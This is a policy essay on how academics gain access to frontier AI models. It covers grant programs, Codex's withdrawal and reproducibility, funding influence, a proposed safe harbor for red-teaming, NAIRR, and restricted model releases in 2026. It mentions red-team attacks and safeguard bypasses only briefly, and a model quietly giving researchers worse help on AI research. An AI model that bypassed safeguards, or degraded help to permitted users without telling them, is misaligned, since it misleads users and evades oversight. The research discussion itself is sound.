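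Most of the projects on the Microsoft Research list for responsible AI also studied models without examining their internals, and several name GPT-4 or related models. A team at Kean University in New Jersey planned to test GPT-4-Turbo and Microsoft Copilot with misleading text and images, and to examine the models' internal mechanisms "if accessible". The Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur compared OpenAI's models with open ones, including LLaMA. The Illinois Institute of Technology's entry includes a paper on activation steering, which changes a model's internal values to alter its behaviour.

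The entries describe proposals and often don't name a model, so an exact count is impossible, but they suggest that API access suited most of the projects AFMR supported. They can't show how many researchers never applied because they needed GPT-4's activations.

### Outputs, open models and security

Defenders of API access reply that much safety research needs only outputs. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees agreed, and one saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in tests of behaviour. Such tests also work on any kind of model and examine the system much as its users experience it. The limits on this research are more often money and missing information. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with token probabilities, flexible fine-tuning, stable versions and better documentation. They left activations out of the core features but expected them to matter more if interpretability methods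 matured.

Another reply is that researchers who need access to a model's internals can use open-weight models. A large one may not fit on a university's machines, but the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open models on shared hardware. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's activations during a run, and receive the results. Bau, one of Casper's co-authors, leads the project from Northeastern University with US National Science Foundation funding. The service solves the hardware problem, but it cannot host a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

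Some findings on open models also hold for closed frontier models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from methods that researchers had developed on open models. This shows that the models share some weaknesses, but not that they work the same way inside. In 2023, interviewees told Bucknall and Trager that open models could barely do some of the things the interviewees wanted to explain, such as keeping track of what *x* and *y* stand for in a conversation. Open models have improved greatly since then, so this objection is weaker now, but it still applies to any ability that appears first in a closed model.

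AuditBench gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its internal tools helped on some versions of Llama 3.3 and did harm on others, although the versions differed only in their fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that results may differ again on other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. A direct test would apply the same internal method to an open and a closed model, but only the closed model's developer can run it or let others do so. Until someone does, open models are useful for developing methods but remain a poor basis for claims about how a particular closed model works.

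Companies also have serious reasons to guard their weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. RUSI, a London defence think tank, lists theft, tampering and use by adversaries among the risks of giving outsiders access in its 2026 paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) accepts these concerns but finds that current APIs give too little access for much research.

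This is a good argument against handing out weights but a weaker one against other kinds of internal access. Casper and colleagues propose letting outsiders run their analyses on the developer's own servers, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with open models. Developers would have to check what leaves the server, because some combinations of internal values could let someone reconstruct the weights. For more sensitive work, researchers could work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors visit plants. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. Neither AFMR nor the Researcher Access Program offered a similar way to study the activations of a closed model.

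## The view that access should not depend on a company's decision

A researcher who relies on a company's credits or models usually has no right to continued access. The company can close the program, retire the model, choose which topics to support or suspend the researcher's account. Critics of programs like AFMR want academics to have more stable access, however generous the company is now.

Microsoft closed AFMR without giving a reason, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program was interrupted before applications reopened in February 2025. AFMR's credits had an end date from the start, so its closure probably hurt people planning their next project more than people in the middle of one. Retiring a model can do damage that closing a program does not, because it also affects published papers.

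### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code, in August 2021, and many academics used it. On a Monday in March 2023 (the European Open Source AI Index gives the month), OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting the model that Thursday. In *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explained what this meant for research.

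To check a published result, another team has to repeat the experiment on the same model, because a small change in a model can greatly change its output. Suppose a team repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5, the replacement OpenAI recommended, and gets a different result. Without access to Codex, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models simply behave differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract and found 96. They thought this was an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. Their search does not support their claim that "hundreds" of papers would no longer be reproducible, and some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without depending on it. Even a few dozen would be many papers to make irreproducible with three days' notice.

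After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex through its researcher program. They had to apply, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". Microsoft also listed Codex in AFMR's call that August, so some academics could use it through Azure instead. But both routes required a company's approval, even for a reader who only wanted to check one result.

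The problem went beyond Codex. At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months, and peer review often takes longer. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested open models such as BLOOM, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a researcher has downloaded. The European Open Source AI Index concludes that reproducible research has to use strictly open models, but that can't be right for research about closed systems, since a study of how GPT-4 treats its users has to use GPT-4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* takes a more moderate position. It finds closed models "generally ill-suited for scientific purposes" but allows for exceptions, and it recommends that researchers justify their choice of model, which is sensible advice for any study that could use either kind.

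### Influence over topics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), a well-known case against company funding by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that funding helps a company look socially responsible, gives it a say in university events and decisions, shapes the questions scientists ask, and helps it find academics who are receptive to its views. A company can influence research in this way without dictating any results. If it mostly funds people already asking convenient questions, the published research will lean toward those questions even if every paper is honest.

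The comparison with tobacco has limits. Lawsuits exposed internal documents showing what the tobacco companies intended, and no similar record exists for grants like AFMR's. AFMR also supported audits and studies of bias that could have embarrassed Microsoft or OpenAI. Finding out whether the program tilted research would require comparing the funded proposals with the rejected ones, which Microsoft holds.

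Some evidence suggests favouritism in who gets access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programs. Applicants without connections may never hear back. This impression comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who decided against such research. It justifies looking more carefully at selection, but it doesn't show how common favouritism is.

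A company can also influence research topics through the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, critics found a paragraph in a 319-page document about the model that described limits on its help with AI research. Nathan Lambert, an outside researcher who works on open models, told Fortune (2026) that losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling. Anthropic said it was concerned about "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

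Anthropic backed down within days, so public pressure can work. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert still wanted a program giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. The episode is more troubling for science than an openly announced ban would have been, because a researcher who doesn't know that a model is giving worse help on some subjects may blame the idea or the experiment instead of the model.

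### Account suspensions and the safe harbor proposal

Researchers who test a model's safeguards have to ask it for things the company forbids, such as hate speech or help with a crime. The terms of service then allow the company to close their accounts, and possibly to sue. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

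The threat of suspension also affects researchers who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues describe people choosing milder tests, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing findings only with personal contacts. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

Their proposal has two parts. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. In the United States, the promise would cover laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to be at the time.

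Under a *technical safe harbor*, the company also promises not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension. The first option has a precedent at the University of Michigan, which acted as intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data. The authors suggest trying the same arrangement through NAIRR.

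These promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out. A company could also weaken the arrangement by working with just a few partners. Still, the arrangement would place little burden on companies, because malicious users would get no protection.

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and adopted part of the idea by extending its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. More recently, companies have been vetting researchers themselves. By June 2026 OpenAI was deciding which security researchers and organisations could use its less restricted models, and Anthropic was planning a formal program of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Vetting can give serious researchers better tools than a safe harbor would, but the company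 still chooses who gets access, which the independent review proposed by Longpre and colleagues was meant to change.

### NAIRR as a public alternative

Proposals for a public computing resource predate ChatGPT. In 2020 the heads of 22 American universities, led by Stanford, asked Congress and the president for a task force on a National Research Cloud, according to CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*. The cloud would offer academics free or discounted computing, along with expert help and better access to government data. The costs that worried them, such as the $1.5 million of compute used to train Google's Meena chatbot, now look modest.

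The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Researchers apply for a particular resource and receive a limited number of hours on its GPUs or nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer). Some partners contribute cloud credits or access to models instead. Requirements vary between machines. Summit, the largest at first, was open only to projects that needed at least a fifth of the system.

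*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. That is far more than AFMR's 200 projects, but NAIRR is for researchers in the United States, so it could not have replaced AFMR for the teams at KAIST or Oxford.

CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six computing resources had a combined capacity of 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second). That equals roughly 5,000 H100s, then a leading AI chip. Meta alone had said it intended to buy 350,000 H100s, 70 times as many, by the end of that year.

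NAIRR users could not have the machines to themselves, since other scientists needed them too. CSET therefore also added up the hours that projects had received, and got about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Dividing this by the combined speed shows how long the full system would take to do that much work:

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 849,000 seconds, or about ten days

All the projects together received the equivalent of ten days on the whole system at full speed. CSET estimated that this was probably enough computing time to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. NAIRR was dividing it among many teams. The total excludes 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not assigned to a specific machine.

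These figures for NAIRR are out of date. Summit, which provided 87.5% of the capacity, was due to retire in October 2024. The other five resources were together equivalent to only about 625 H100s, though the pilot has added more resources since CSET's count.

The pilot was originally due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn it into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single portal, coordinate the organisations that provide computing, and train and support users. Bruch puts NSF's award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year for staff and services, too little to buy a machine that could compete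 with a large AI company's.

### Does public access solve the problem?

NAIRR still depends partly on the companies. Microsoft's pledge of $20 million in Azure credits is worth nearly three years of the operations center's award. By the time of its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft had made 38 grants under that pledge, for work on subjects such as protein design, agriculture and AI safety. A researcher with one of these grants depends on Azure much as an AFMR grantee did. If the project uses a closed model, the model's developer can retire it, as OpenAI did with Codex.

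The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's effects on society, warned of this kind of dependence in 2021, saying that a national resource could entrench the large cloud companies. If the government buys or accepts computing from these few companies, they gain public money and prestige, and a generation of students learns to work on their platforms.

Defenders of NAIRR reply that waiting for a fully public system would leave many researchers with nothing. NSF says the partnership supported work that "may have been difficult or impossible to pursue" otherwise. The pilot's first machines also weaken the strongest form of the criticism, because the six resources CSET examined came from federal laboratories and academic computing centres, not commercial clouds. The government can build or fund more of these resources, but it has no closed frontier model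 of its own to offer, so the criticism has more force for researchers who need one.

Public money is not secure either. Congress decides NSF's budget each year, and NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* makes any expansion of the center's duties depend partly on "availability of funds". Governments also choose which topics to fund. NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that the cancelled grants included projects on detecting deepfakes.

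A public program can therefore fail researchers in some of the same ways as a company's, but more people can contest its decisions. Congress can question NSF and change its budget, while a rejected AFMR applicant could only try again. Having both kinds of program is also safer than having only one, provided the public one does not rely on the same donors for everything.

### Restricted releases in 2026

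For most of AFMR's existence, the main obstacles to using a frontier model were money and the limits of an API. In 2026 some models were unavailable even to people who could pay. Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, only to organisations it selected, and OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its cybersecurity model. Axios reported that by early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, more than 200 companies and governments could use Mythos Preview.

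On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government was worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

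The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that both models were available again to their previous users by 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. In October, when the rules were still secret, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*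 that it was unclear which models they covered. The June order and the request to OpenAI show that the government can influence access, whether or not the system is called licensing.

The direct effect on academics seems to have been small. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But Fable 5 users had even less notice than Codex users. Reports from those weeks focused on companies and government agencies, so there is little evidence about university projects.

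The nationality rule could do more harm if it returned, because many university labs include doctoral students from abroad. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order user by user, some members of a team could have used a model that their colleagues could not. NAIRR would not have helped, because the order applied to the models regardless of how people accessed them.

Selective release also makes results harder to check. If an approved organisation publishes a finding about Mythos, other researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, but the 2026 releases gave researchers without approval less access.

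### The companies' reply

Companies can reply that these objections apply to badly designed grants, and that a grant need not give its donor control. Microsoft's gifts through the External Red Team Alliance, for example, are unrestricted. OpenAI, which is offering free access to 100,000 academics, says it does not want "to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". Each participant gets a year of access comparable to a $200-a-month subscription, worth about $2,400, and can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

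These terms give researchers real freedom once they are in, but the company still decides who gets in and whether the support continues.

Companies can also say that many projects would not exist without their grants. This is probably true, since few academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had any budget for cloud computing. It is a good reason to keep the grants, but not to make a whole field depend on them. The Oxford team behind PRISM drew on many donors, so no single donor controlled the project. A small lab without Oxford's contacts would find it much harder to attract that many donors.
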